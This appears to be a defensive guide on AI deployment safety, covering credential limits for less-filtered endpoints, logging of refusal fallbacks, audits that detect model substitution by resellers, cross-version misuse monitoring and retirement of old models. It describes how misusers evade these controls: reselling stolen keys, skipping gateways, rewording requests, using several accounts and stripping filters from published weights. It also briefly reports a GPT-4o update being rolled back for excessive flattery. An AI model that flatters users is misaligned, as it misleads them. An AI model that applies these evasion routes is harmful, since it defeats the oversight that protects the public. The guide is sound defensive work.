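### Limit what a stolen credential can do

Suppose Fernhill has moderators who review messages that pupils have reported. They use a model with its content filters off, because the filters would block the bullying and threats that it has to sort. One day a programmer accidentally publishes the key to that endpoint. The damage has a simple upper limit:

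most requests a thief can send = daily limit × days until the key stops working

If a stolen key lasts a year and allows 500 requests a day, the thief could send up to 182,500 requests. A seven-day key reduces that to 3,500. A credential that lasts an hour allows at most 500, unless the daily limit resets during that hour. Without a daily limit, the thief could send far more than these totals before the key expired.

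No single control is enough, because each leaves an opening for some kind of attacker.

| Control | Weakness it addresses | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-lived credentials tied to one program** | A leaked key works for months | An attacker who controls the program's server |
| **Permission for each model** | One key opens every model | Misuse of the permitted model |
| **Limits on location** | A key works from anywhere | An attacker inside the company's network |
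| **Limits on volume** | A thief can resell access to many people | A few carefully chosen requests |
| **Separate logging** | Misuse is lost among ordinary traffic | Requests that resemble approved work |
| **Expiry and renewal** | Access outlasts the job that justified it | Misuse before the renewal date |
| **Blocking direct connections** | Software can skip the gateway's filters and logs | Mistakes in the gateway's own rules |

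**Short-lived credentials.** Anthropic requires organisations in its cyber programme to replace API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. According to the settings page for developers' accounts, organisations in the two higher tiers must already turn API keys off. Anthropic instead recommends *workload identity federation*, in which a program proves its identity through the system it runs on and receives a temporary credential. Programmers then have no long-lived key to publish.

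People's logins need protection too. For their more permissive access, OpenAI and Anthropic require sign-in methods that resist phishing, such as physical security keys, which won't send a usable code to a fake login page. Anthropic also asks for background checks and company-controlled devices in its higher tiers. It relies on customers to confirm some of these measures, so customers should also test their own controls.

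Approval for an organisation shouldn't give every program inside it the same access. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, a grant applies only to the workspaces an administrator chooses, which can't include the default workspace. OpenAI has organisations enable Daybreak for particular projects, and each request gets the usual refusals unless someone turns on reduced refusals for it. On Anthropic's Team plan, by contrast, approval covers every user, including people who do no security work.

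At Fernhill, the moderation program's credential should grant access only to the moderation model. If it also granted access to the staff tool's fine-tuned copy, anyone who stole the credential could use both.

OpenAI accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses on the customer's approved list. A rule based on countries would be much easier to get past. Microsoft alleges that Storm-2139's tunnel into Azure used an Amazon address in Virginia, so a rule that admitted all American addresses might have let it through.

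Volume limits are most useful against resale, because a reseller must send enough requests to serve many buyers. Fernhill can set the limit slightly above the number of requests its moderators send on their busiest day and investigate when traffic approaches it. The limit does little against a patient attacker who needs only ten good answers about hacking.

Providers also have rules against resale. OpenAI bars customers from passing Daybreak access to outsiders. Anthropic reviews each outside service separately and does not yet accept products whose customers can write prompts for the model. A security firm can get approval for its own staff to use Claude on a client's behalf if the client receives only work the staff have reviewed. These rules help honest firms avoid accidentally reselling access, but dishonest firms will ignore them.

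An endpoint with fewer filters should have its own log, because an alarm for dangerous content is of little use where such content is normal. The log should record who sent each request, for which project and against which system. Anthropic requires in-house red teams, which attack their own organisation's systems to test them, to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. A reviewer can compare the log with the approvals to look for requests that match no approved test.

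Providers may also decide where to offer access with fewer filters based on the monitoring available. Anthropic's cyber programme requires human review of automated warnings by default, but Amazon Bedrock doesn't yet support this review. Anthropic therefore limits the programme on Bedrock to organisations that already have an exemption from data retention. These customers are monitored less, so the other controls matter more for them.

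**Expiry and renewal.** Permission to use an endpoint should end on a fixed date unless a manager confirms that the person still needs it. Replacing the key every week doesn't help if an employee who has moved to the sales team automatically receives each new one. A test for one client might justify a month of access, and Fernhill's moderators might renew theirs every quarter.

**Direct connections.** Many companies put their own filters and logs in a gateway, but a program with a provider credential can often call the provider directly and skip both. To prevent this, Fernhill should keep the credential only on the gateway and block other machines from reaching the provider's endpoint. If the provider supports a list of approved addresses, Fernhill should put only the gateway's address on it. An engineer can then test this by sending a harmless request from an ordinary laptop with a valid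 credential, which should fail.

### What verification costs honest users

Verification lets a provider keep strict filters for the public without stopping defenders from doing their jobs. In OpenAI's comparison, a verified defender received the demonstration that standard GPT-5.5 had refused to write. But OpenAI chose that example, and it doesn't show how many false positives verification removes overall. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards will still block some permitted work.

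Small organisations can find it hard to get approval for modified filters. *Azure OpenAI API* (Bell, 2026) describes a startup that needed to process sensitive discussions. It had already set Microsoft's filter to block only high-risk content, but the filter still blocked a prompt in which Bell found nothing high-risk. The startup applied for modified filters, and Microsoft rejected the application, giving the reason as "Unmanaged". Microsoft also said it was not accepting applications to become a managed customer, so the startup had no obvious way to qualify.

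Anthropic gives small applicants more options. Individuals can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A small testing firm that wants Red Team Access but lacks a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs two certified testers, evidence of recent work and a business registration at least a year old. The registration requirement is reasonable protection against criminals using newly registered companies, but it also excludes honest new firms.

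Someone's eligibility can depend as much on how they reach the model as on their work. In August 2026 a user of the coding tool Cursor asked on its forum how to join Anthropic's programme, and the reply in the thread, *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, was that only enterprise teams could join through Cursor. Identity checks are another obstacle. Anthropic rejects digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper identification, which may be all that a qualified researcher has while waiting for a replacement passport.

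People who can't get approval may turn to an open model with no monitoring, as Hugging Face did when Anthropic's models refused to help it respond to an attack. Providers should therefore reduce false positives for everyone before they ask more people for verification. Anthropic did this when it rewrote its biology classifier, and users with ordinary health questions benefited without having to submit documents. Verification is better suited to requests that are still dangerous when the filter is as precise as possible.

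Approval also creates a small group of accounts that are unusually valuable to attackers. If each approved user has a 1% chance of losing control of an account in a year, and these losses are independent, the chance that at least one user loses control is about 22% for 25 users, Anthropic's limit for Specialized Access, and 53% for 75, its limit for Red Team Access. Defense Access has no default limit, and at 500 users the chance would exceed 99%. Identity checks don't lower this risk much, since a thief uses an account whose owner has already passed them. They also can't predict whether an approved employee will later misuse the access.

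An organisation can reduce the risk by approving fewer people than the limit allows. Anthropic advises giving each person the lowest tier that covers their work, and giving no grant to people who don't need one. Anthropic also counts every organisation administrator towards the limits in developers' accounts, even those who never test anything. If the total exceeds the limit, every workspace loses its relaxed access until the organisation removes someone.

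## Check which model answered and spot downgrades in use

Even with fallback rules and access controls in place, a company needs a separate record of which model answered each request, because a router or fallback can override the model name in the request. If the company logs only the requested name, an answer from Claude Opus 4.8 to a request for Claude Fable 5 would be recorded as coming from Claude Fable 5.

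### The provider's record of each attempt

Anthropic returns a `model` field with each answer that names the model that wrote it. If a second model took over during that turn, a marker in the content names both models and gives the category of the refusal. The `usage.iterations` list has an entry for every attempt, including those a classifier stopped, with the model's name and the amount of text it read and wrote. Bricken and colleagues advise developers to use this list for their statistics on which models served their requests.

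The list is especially useful after the first switch in a conversation. For about an hour, Anthropic keeps a record of which model took over and normally sends later turns straight to that model. This "sticky routing" avoids paying for a refusal that would probably recur. No model refuses on those later turns, so their answers carry no marker, but the list still labels them as fallback answers. If the switch comes on the second of ten turns, a program that counts markers will find one answer from Opus 4.8 when there may have been nine.

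Streaming can also cause a logging program to record the wrong model, because the first event in a streamed answer names whichever model starts writing. The table shows what a developer would see when streaming from Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as the fallback.

| What happened | Model named at the start | Marker | Attempts in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fable 5 answered** | Fable 5 | No | Fable 5 |
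| **Classifier stopped Fable 5 before it wrote anything** | Opus 4.8 | Yes | Fable 5, then Opus 4.8 |
| **Classifier stopped Fable 5 partway** | Fable 5 | Yes | Fable 5, then Opus 4.8 |
| **Later turn went straight to the fallback** | Opus 4.8 | No | Opus 4.8 |

A fallback entry doesn't prove that the fallback model answered, because that model may have refused too. The program should also check the stop reason.

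Ordinary error monitoring misses refusals because Anthropic returns them as successful responses. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alert when the gap between them grows. A growing gap may mean that part of the application omits the fallback setting, or that a homemade retry handler is sending refused requests somewhere else. Sticky turns need their own count, because each one adds a fallback answer without adding a refusal.

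OpenAI's equivalent is the request log. When OpenAI began rerouting suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, it told developers that the log would show which model responded. In February 2026, a subscriber noticed that the coding tool had become slower and felt different. They turned on detailed logs, found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in the completed response, and posted the entry in *Ask HN* (2026). Few users would go to that trouble, so an application should save the serving model's name automatically.

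The log should record the name of the requested model beside the name of the model that answered, because a switch is visible only when the two differ. The AI Security Institute's Inspect software stores both names for every answer, including sticky turns. It also totals the switches for each test task across all the agents that worked on it.

### How fallback changes test results

Fable 5 refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions that Vals AI, a company that tests models, used Opus 4.8 as a fallback, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026). GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, was one of the tests most affected. Fable 5's score in the results table of Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* is 93.18%, which counts the fallback answers. When Vals AI counted every refusal as a failure, Fable 5 scored 55.56% and fell from second place to 94th, according to *Claude's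 Benchmark Problems*, an article from the newsletter The Batch.

Neither figure measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science. Opus 4.8 scored 92.42% when Vals AI tested it alone. If Opus 4.8 did equally well on the questions that Fable 5 refused, it must have answered about 41% of the test, and Fable 5 got about 94% of the remaining questions right. The two models were therefore nearly equal on this test, and the large drop came from the filter. Customers who use the fallback can reasonably expect about the higher score, and those who don't can expect about the lower one.

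An overall score can hide all this. Counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's score on the Vals Index, which combines several tests, only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%.

The effect persisted in the next model, Fable 5.1. Vals AI ran it with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, which were used in 195 of the 262 tasks in the SRE Bench test. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 22.90% when those tasks are counted normally and 10.69% when they are counted as failures. These scores imply 60 successes, 32 of which involved a fallback model.

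Fallback can distort safety tests in the same way. Suppose Fernhill sends 1,000 harmful requests to Large 3, and a filter passes 400 of them to Large 2. Large 3 gives 4 harmful answers to the 600 requests it handles, and Large 2 gives 36 to its 400. The harm rate for the whole route is 4%, which is the right measure of a user's chance of getting a harmful answer. But if the test log names only Large 3, Fernhill's engineers might spend months improving a model that fails 0.7% of the time, while the fallback fails 9% of the time.

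### Test the model's identity when the label may be false

Provider records are useful only if the provider is honest and competent. A reseller can write any name in the `model` field, so the customer has to judge which model answered from the answers alone.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this into a statistical test that compares an endpoint with a *reference*, a copy of the model that the tester trusts. For an open model, the reference can be the published weights running on the tester's own computer.

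1. The tester picks about 25 prompts. Gao and colleagues used fragments of Wikipedia articles and asked the model to continue each one.
2. The tester collects about 10 answers per prompt from the endpoint and another 10 from the reference, with the same settings. Random variation between answers is useful here, because the test compares the whole range of answers each side gives.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same character.
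4. The program averages these counts for pairs within the reference, for pairs within the endpoint, and for pairs with one answer from each. It combines the averages into a distance:

*D* = (reference with reference) + (endpoint with endpoint) − 2 × (reference with endpoint)

5. The program mixes all the answers together, deals them at random into two groups, and recalculates *D*. It repeats this many times to find out how large *D* gets by chance.

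Suppose Fernhill tests Open 1, which another company hosts. On average, two reference answers match in 120 positions, two of the host's answers match in 150, and a reference answer matches a host answer in 100. The distance *D* is 120 + 150 − 2 × 100 = 70. If the host served the same model in the same way, the three averages would be about equal and *D* would be close to zero. If only 3 of 1,000 random shuffles produce a distance of 70 or more, chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

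In simulations, the test detected altered copies of a model, such as compressed ones, with a median success rate of 77.4%. It nearly always detected a swap between unrelated models but caught only about 75% of swaps between some Llama models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models in summer 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published.

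A difference in answers doesn't show what caused it. One host's version of Llama-3 8B gave answers about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. The host could have swapped the model, but compression or a mistake in the settings could also move the answers that far. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found large distances between honest copies that ran on different serving software. In its tests of compressed copies of smaller models, the same method detected the compression less than 20% of the time, often little more than its 5% false alarm rate.

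### Newer audits and partial substitution

Later methods try to tolerate harmless differences and to catch a seller that replaces only some of the answers.

*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests endpoints with questions about obscure facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. A model often gives the same wrong answer to such a question every time, while other models give different answers. The auditor keeps the questions that the official endpoint answers consistently, and measures how often that endpoint still contradicts itself on them. If that rate is at most 15%, an honest reseller has only about a 4% chance of giving 22 or more mismatched answers to 100 questions, so 22 mismatches would justify an alarm. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the questions are ready. In a field test of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, seven were inconsistent with the official models.

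Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random numbers or strings instead. Models are bad at randomness in characteristic ways, which makes some outputs unusual for the advertised model. If such outputs make up a share *a* of the genuine model's answers, *q* of the substitute's and *f* of the endpoint's, the share of requests going to the substitute is roughly

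(*f* − *a*) / (*q* − *a*)

With *a* = 2%, *q* = 60% and *f* = 19.4%, that gives 30%.

*API-TAIL* describes a method for open models. The auditor runs the advertised model's weights and measures how surprising each returned answer would be if that model had written it. An unusual temperature (the setting for randomness) makes the whole batch look odd, so the auditor first finds the temperature that best fits the batch. The auditor then counts the answers that are still very surprising and compares that count with the counts from 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

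| Audit | What the auditor needs | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gao and colleagues** | About 250 answers each from the endpoint and a reference | Median of 77.4% for altered copies | 5%, by design |
| **Fang and colleagues** | Access to the official endpoint | 155 of 155 full substitutions; 95% in simulations with 15% of requests replaced | None in 16 tests |
| **Zhang, Zhang and Qin** | Samples from the genuine model and likely substitutes | 85% with 30% of requests replaced, for pairs that a pilot could tell apart | 1.7% |
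| ***API-TAIL*** | The model's weights and 200 answers | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of requests replaced | At most 6.9% across 26 honest endpoints |

*API-TAIL* did worst in three cases, all involving Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the model under test. In one of them, which used ordinary user settings and a copy from the developer's own platform, the audit never detected 10% substitution, even with 400 requests. It detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. An older release from the same family is an obvious substitute and is likely to have weaker safeguards, so a clean result from this audit offers little reassurance that one wasn't used.

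A customer can also wrongly accuse an honest seller. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared pairs of providers offering the same model, found differences in 14 of 15 pairs, and attributed them to compression and low-level software. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) reports that gateways may also cut prompts or answers short. A customer who finds a difference should ask the seller about such causes before alleging fraud. The cause matters less for safety, because any unexplained difference is a reason to repeat the matched harm test on that endpoint.

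A dishonest seller may also recognise the audit. Requests for random digits are easy to spot, and the seller could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a substitute. Fang and colleagues use questions that look more like ordinary ones and are easy to replace, but they acknowledge that their method can't withstand a seller that recognises every test question. Audits work better if the customer spreads them through normal traffic and repeats them, since the seller can change models the day after passing one.

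### Unofficial resellers and measured safety

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. It found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services.

Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) failed an identity test that compares their answers with those of known models. Three more were matched to the right model but still differed from it substantially. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most closely resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In a controlled trial with known models, the test wrongly flagged 3% of genuine models and missed 5% of substitutions, so test error alone is unlikely to explain the eleven failures.

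Resold versions of a model sometimes tested as safer than the official version and sometimes as less safe. The researchers used published jailbreaks and scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). Under one attack, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 and the resold versions scored about 0.67. Under another, the official GPT-5 mini scored 0.01 and one resold version scored 0.05. Both GPT-5 mini scores are low, but a safety researcher who bought access from that reseller would have reported a score five times the official one.

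The three resold Gemini endpoints may have scored lower because they gave poorer answers to everything, including harmful requests, rather than because they had better safeguards. They got only about 37% of medical exam questions right, compared with 83.82% for the official endpoint. Yet the identity test matched all three to Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a customer who ran only that test would have accepted endpoints that behaved very differently from the official model. A company that has to buy through a reseller should therefore test the endpoint for harm and accuracy even if its identity seems right.

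### Signals that a user is trying several versions

The provider has the opposite problem. It knows which model answered but not why a request arrived there. Three patterns deserve attention.

**A refused request reappears on another version.** The simplest check compares *hashes*, short codes that a program computes from a text. It finds only exact repeats, because changing one letter changes the whole hash. To find reworded requests, the provider can use a model that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and look for lists that are close together. Before raising an alarm, the provider should exclude switches that its own systems made or suggested, such as OpenAI's offer to retry with a faster model.

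**One account spreads related requests over several versions.** Someone might ask a large model to outline a harmful project, then ask smaller ones for the parts it refused. To see the whole project, the provider has to group requests by subject. Evaluators such as Vals AI and developers choosing which model to buy also send related requests to many models. Their requests usually follow a fixed list, whereas someone assembling a project tends to build on earlier answers.

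**Harmful topics suddenly increase on an old endpoint.** Suppose an old version normally receives 20 flagged requests a day, and the provider sets an alarm at 35. Chance variation alone would set it off only about once every two years, but real traffic comes in bursts, and a history class studying terrorism could exceed 35 in an afternoon. The provider should watch the number of flagged requests as well as their share of traffic, because the share can rise without any increase in misuse. When ordinary customers move to a newer model, the old endpoint's total might fall from 10,000 requests a day to 2,000, and the same 20 flagged requests would rise from 0.2% of traffic to 1%.

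The first two patterns don't show up in separate logs. At Fernhill, the log for Large 3 might contain a single refusal, which is routine, and the log for Small 3 a single answer to a request that its weaker classifier rated harmless. Only a table that combines both logs, sorted by account and time, shows that the second request repeated the first.

That table requires every route to record the account, the time, the conversation, the model requested, the model that answered, any refusal, and a hash or other representation of the text. An application that sends all its users' requests through one account also needs to pass along an identifier for each user, like the one OpenAI accepts. Otherwise, two pupils at the same school would look like one person trying two models.

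### A worked alert

Suppose Fernhill's models refuse 5,000 requests a day, of which 50 come from people seeking harmful answers and 4,950 are false positives. Fernhill wants an alert whenever an account resends a refused request to a less protected version within 24 hours.

Honest users have a good reason to try another version after a mistaken refusal. If 10% of them do, that makes 495 retries. If 80% of the attackers do, that makes another 40. Fernhill's matching software recognises 80% of the repeats, so it raises 396 false alerts and 32 genuine ones. The share of false alerts is

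396 / (396 + 32) = 92.5%

Reviewing every alert would take 71 hours a day at ten minutes each. Fernhill could review an account only after it has triggered three alerts in a week. If that leaves 10 of the false alerts and 16 of the genuine ones, the work becomes manageable.

| Rule | Genuine alerts | False alerts | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Every repeated request** | 32 | 396 | 71 hours |
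| **Third repeat within a week** | 16 | 10 | 4.3 hours |

The stricter rule misses half the attackers the first one catches, including anyone who succeeds on the first or second attempt. Fernhill can use both rules by treating them like the alarms for steered requests. A first repeat would go automatically to Large 3, and a person would review only the accounts that reach three.

Improving the filters would help more than improving the alert. If Fernhill halved its mistaken refusals, the first rule would raise 198 false alerts instead of 396 and still catch all 32 real cases. These rates are invented, so a company should run the rule silently for a few weeks and have people check a sample of the alerts before relying on it.

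### What monitoring across versions misses

Attackers can evade the alert most easily by rewording their requests. If the software then recognises only 30% of the repeats, genuine alerts fall from 32 to 12, while the 396 false alerts remain. Fernhill could accept looser matches, but that would also link more unrelated requests.

Using several accounts has a similar effect, because a person who gets a refusal on one account and an answer on another leaves two histories that each look ordinary. The provider can look for shared payment details or devices, but these links are weak evidence. For example, thirty pupils in a classroom may share an internet connection and an assignment, and so send similar requests.

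A user may also take the refused request to a different company. The first company then has a record of the refusal and the second has a record of the answer, but neither can link the two. If the user runs an open model at home instead, no company has a record of the answer.

Privacy rules may limit how long a company can keep such records and whether it can link them to a person. A company can reduce the intrusion by storing less. Anthropic's sticky routing, for example, needs only a hash of the earlier conversation and the name of the model that answered, so it doesn't store the messages themselves. A monitoring system could also use hashes to catch exact repeats, but to find reworded requests it would need a fuller representation of the text, which may itself be sensitive.

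On routes with zero data retention, the provider may have no stored records to join. It can still count each account's refusals as they happen, if its agreement with the customer allows that, and restrict the account when the count gets too high. But if the request that succeeds goes to a route that keeps neither records nor counts, the provider will have a record of the refusal but not of the success.

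## Retire old versions or extend protection to them

If monitoring shows that people are taking refused requests to an old model version, the company has to decide whether to withdraw that version, keep it available behind current classifiers or retrain it.

| Choice | Main work | Main cost | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Withdraw it** | Find its users, give notice and close every endpoint | Customers have to repeat their tests and may pay more | The version until its last endpoint closes, and any copies held elsewhere |
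| **Keep it behind current classifiers** | Connect the classifiers, reset their thresholds and repeat the matched test | More computation and new false positives | Requests the classifiers miss, which meet only the old refusals |
| **Retrain it** | Train it further, then repeat the safety and quality tests | The behaviour that customers kept it for may change | The original, if it stays online, and fine-tuned copies of it |

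Only withdrawing an old version makes it unavailable through the company's own routes, and for Fernhill, removing the weakest version reduced risk far more than improving the best one. Much of the work is finding everyone who still depends on the old version. Customers can download their Claude usage by access key and model, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a field that software can read.

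Retiring a model can also break other safeguards. A request to a retired Claude model returns a "not found" error, and a gateway that treats every error as an outage will pass the request to the next model on its list. The retired model may also be a fallback for another model. Fable 5.2 sends flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic could retire as early as 28 May 2027, but Anthropic has promised to keep Fable 5.2 until at least 9 November 2027. It will have to keep Opus 4.8 for longer or test a new destination for those requests.

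A company can retire a version in stages. In September 2026 Google limited its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had used them before. This kind of limit stops new users from choosing an old model for its weaker protection, but it makes accounts that still have access more attractive to thieves.

Classifiers that work on text are the quickest protection to add, since several versions can share them, but their thresholds still need testing on each version. In an example with invented figures, Fernhill's old phone app, which runs Large 2, gets the output classifier that engineers tuned for Large 3. On Large 3, the classifier catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. On Large 2, it catches only 80% and wrongly blocks 0.5%, because Large 2 puts harmful details inside longer explanations and its users ask about different subjects. Lowering the threshold brings detection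 back to 90% but raises wrong blocks to 1.2%. If the app gives 10,000 harmless answers a day, the classifier then blocks 120 of them instead of 50. A company that copied the threshold without testing it would not know how many harmful answers the classifier missed or how many harmless ones it blocked.

Retraining can strengthen the version's own refusals, which also helps when a classifier misses something. But an update can have unwanted effects. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026). Developers also need to retest any activation probe after an update, and perhaps retrain it.

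The company can release the retrained model under a new name and date so that customers can test it before they switch. The original then stays online until the company withdraws it, so retraining often only postpones a withdrawal.

### Why old versions stay online

Many developers keep an old version because they have built and tested a product around its exact behaviour. On OpenAI's community forum, users have asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until another model behaves the same way, and warned that losing an image model could break the look of a game. In regulated fields such as medicine or finance, a company may have to repeat an approval after changing the model, so the old version can stay in use for years even if everyone involved would prefer the new one.

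Researchers need old versions to repeat their experiments. Wu, for example, collected 61,846 posts about GPT-4o and used GPT-4o mini to classify them. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4o mini on 14 January 2027. After that, other researchers won't be able to rerun the classification with that model through the standard API.

Retiring old versions can also raise developers' costs. In a forum thread, *Are Gemini discontinuation dates also applying to Vertex API calls?*, a developer had chosen Gemini 2.0 Flash for its low cost and learned shortly before launch that the model would be discontinued in two months. The developer feared having to move to a model that cost many times more.

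Providers have their own reasons to keep old models. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, says in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) that routers let companies keep using models they have already paid to train. But serving a model takes up computing capacity, and Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones.

Users can also become attached to a model's manner, which was part of the reason OpenAI found GPT-4o so difficult to withdraw.

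### GPT-4o's return and withdrawal

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted it had been a mistake to suddenly remove models people depended on for their work. In October he promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults.

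Three months later, on 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that users had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives an estimate of about 100,000 people, though the number may have been several times higher.

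The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that gave another reason for retiring GPT-4o. OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain and that they preferred to move users to safer models. A California judge had just combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI involving users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide or suffered mental breakdowns and, in at least one case, killed someone else.

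A support group had also collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. That count is weak evidence that GPT-4o was worse than other models, because it was the default for a long time and most ChatGPT users would have been talking to it. The reported difficulty of containing the harm is a stronger reason to withdraw the model, since it suggests that OpenAI doubted that the safeguards around it were enough.

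Some users said GPT-4o had helped them through a crisis, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions to keep it. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the campaign and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of them (27%). Other people objected because they had spent a long time learning the model's quirks and building their work around its answers. A warmer replacement might satisfy users who were emotionally attached to GPT-4o without helping those who had built their work around it.

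API access did not end at the same time. The table combines dates from the January announcement, OpenAI's *Deprecations* and the company's current schedule.

| Route to GPT-4o | Notice given | End date | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT, ordinary use** | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| **Programming interface, "chatgpt-4o-latest"** | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
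| **Programming interface, May 2024 version** | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 184 days |
| **Programming interface, August and November 2024 versions** | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

Business, enterprise and education customers could also use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) says API access ended in February 2026, but that date applies only to "chatgpt-4o-latest", the version that followed ChatGPT's updates. Developers can use the last two dated versions until eleven months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT.

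That gap is defensible if most developers were using GPT-4o for tasks such as sorting documents. But Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some of the most attached users turned to the programming interface to build their own versions of GPT-4o. OpenAI's safety routing was a ChatGPT feature, so these users may have lost a safeguard they had before the withdrawal. A company that retires a version for safety reasons should therefore check where its heaviest users are likely to go, and close or protect that route first.

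The dispute also led to advice on how to withdraw a model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of the first 48 hours after GPT-5's launch, recommends gradual changes, clear schedules and a short period when the old and new models are both available. OpenAI later retired other models from ChatGPT more slowly than it had GPT-4o, giving 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

Giving users longer notice before retiring a version makes it easier for them to switch, but it also keeps a poorly protected version available for longer. A company can ease this tradeoff by adding its current classifiers to the old version on the day it announces the retirement. Customers may tolerate a higher rate of false positives for three months than they would for three years.

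### Retirement schedules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The three companies promise very different amounts of notice for their programming interfaces.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google's Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimum notice** | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised variants and image models, sometimes two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | No fixed period |
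| **Recent example** | GPT-5: 11 June to 11 December 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5: 23 November 2026 to 22 January 2027 | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 2 November to 1 December 2026 |
| **Requests after the end date** | Refused on the standard interface | Return an error | Fail, or go automatically to a newer model |

OpenAI allows itself to retire models on shorter notice for safety or legal reasons. It gave only 92 days' notice for the last GPT-4o versions and for GPT-4.1, and its schedule doesn't include a reason. A poster on its forum complained that this notice was shorter than required.

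Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to the platforms it runs itself and to Microsoft Foundry. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-run service on Google Cloud set their own schedules, so a model retired from the Claude API may still be available elsewhere. An inventory therefore needs a retirement date for each model on each platform.

Google's published shutdown dates are the earliest on which it might shut a model down, according to its *Gemini deprecations*. They can be a poor guide to when a model will become unavailable. In June 2026, the earliest date for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 16 October. On 18 September, Google said the 2.5 models were not being retired and would stay available until further notice. Then, on 2 November, it gave 29 days' warning that it would redirect Gemini 2.5 Pro requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Newer models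 can disappear even sooner after release. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and was redirecting its requests by 8 October, eight weeks later.

Automatic redirection improves safety because it moves forgotten programs and old phone apps off the retired model even if nobody updates them. But the replacement for Gemini 2.5 Pro comes from Google's faster Flash range and may not refuse more reliably in every field. Google also warns of changes that can break existing code, and a broken call may trigger an application's fallback. The price may change as well. Gemini 3.8 Flash is due to double in price in January, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

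Customers should run the matched test on the replacement before the switch and record the date in their logs.

### Stored weights and published weights

A company can retire a model without deleting it. A model with 500 billion weights at 16 bits each takes up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Serving the model requires keeping those weights loaded in the fast memory of several expensive AI chips. Storage costs little and gives users no access to the model, so the company can keep the weights for research or to bring the model back later, without leaving the old version open to misuse.

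Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It acknowledges that retiring models has downsides, including lost access for researchers, safety risks and risks to the models' welfare. A model that returns after several years would need current classifiers and new testing, since people would have had years to find ways around its original safeguards. Anthropic also has to protect stored weights from theft, because a thief could run them without its filters.

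Retirement can also leave some customers with access to a model. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity and keep using a model after its shutdown date. That may suit a hospital that needs more time to get a new approval, but the company still needs to keep the model in its inventory, assign it an owner and test it regularly.

None of these choices works on weights that a developer has published. Anyone who downloaded them can keep running the model, remove the filters around it and train away its refusals. The developer can publish a safer version, close its own endpoint and ask hosting companies to remove the old files, but it can't change or recall the copies that other people hold.

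If a model's weights have been published, closing the developer's own endpoint may achieve little, and could reduce protection if honest users move to copies with no classifiers or monitoring. Keeping a protected endpoint open can therefore be the better choice. Withdrawal makes more sense when the weights have stayed private.

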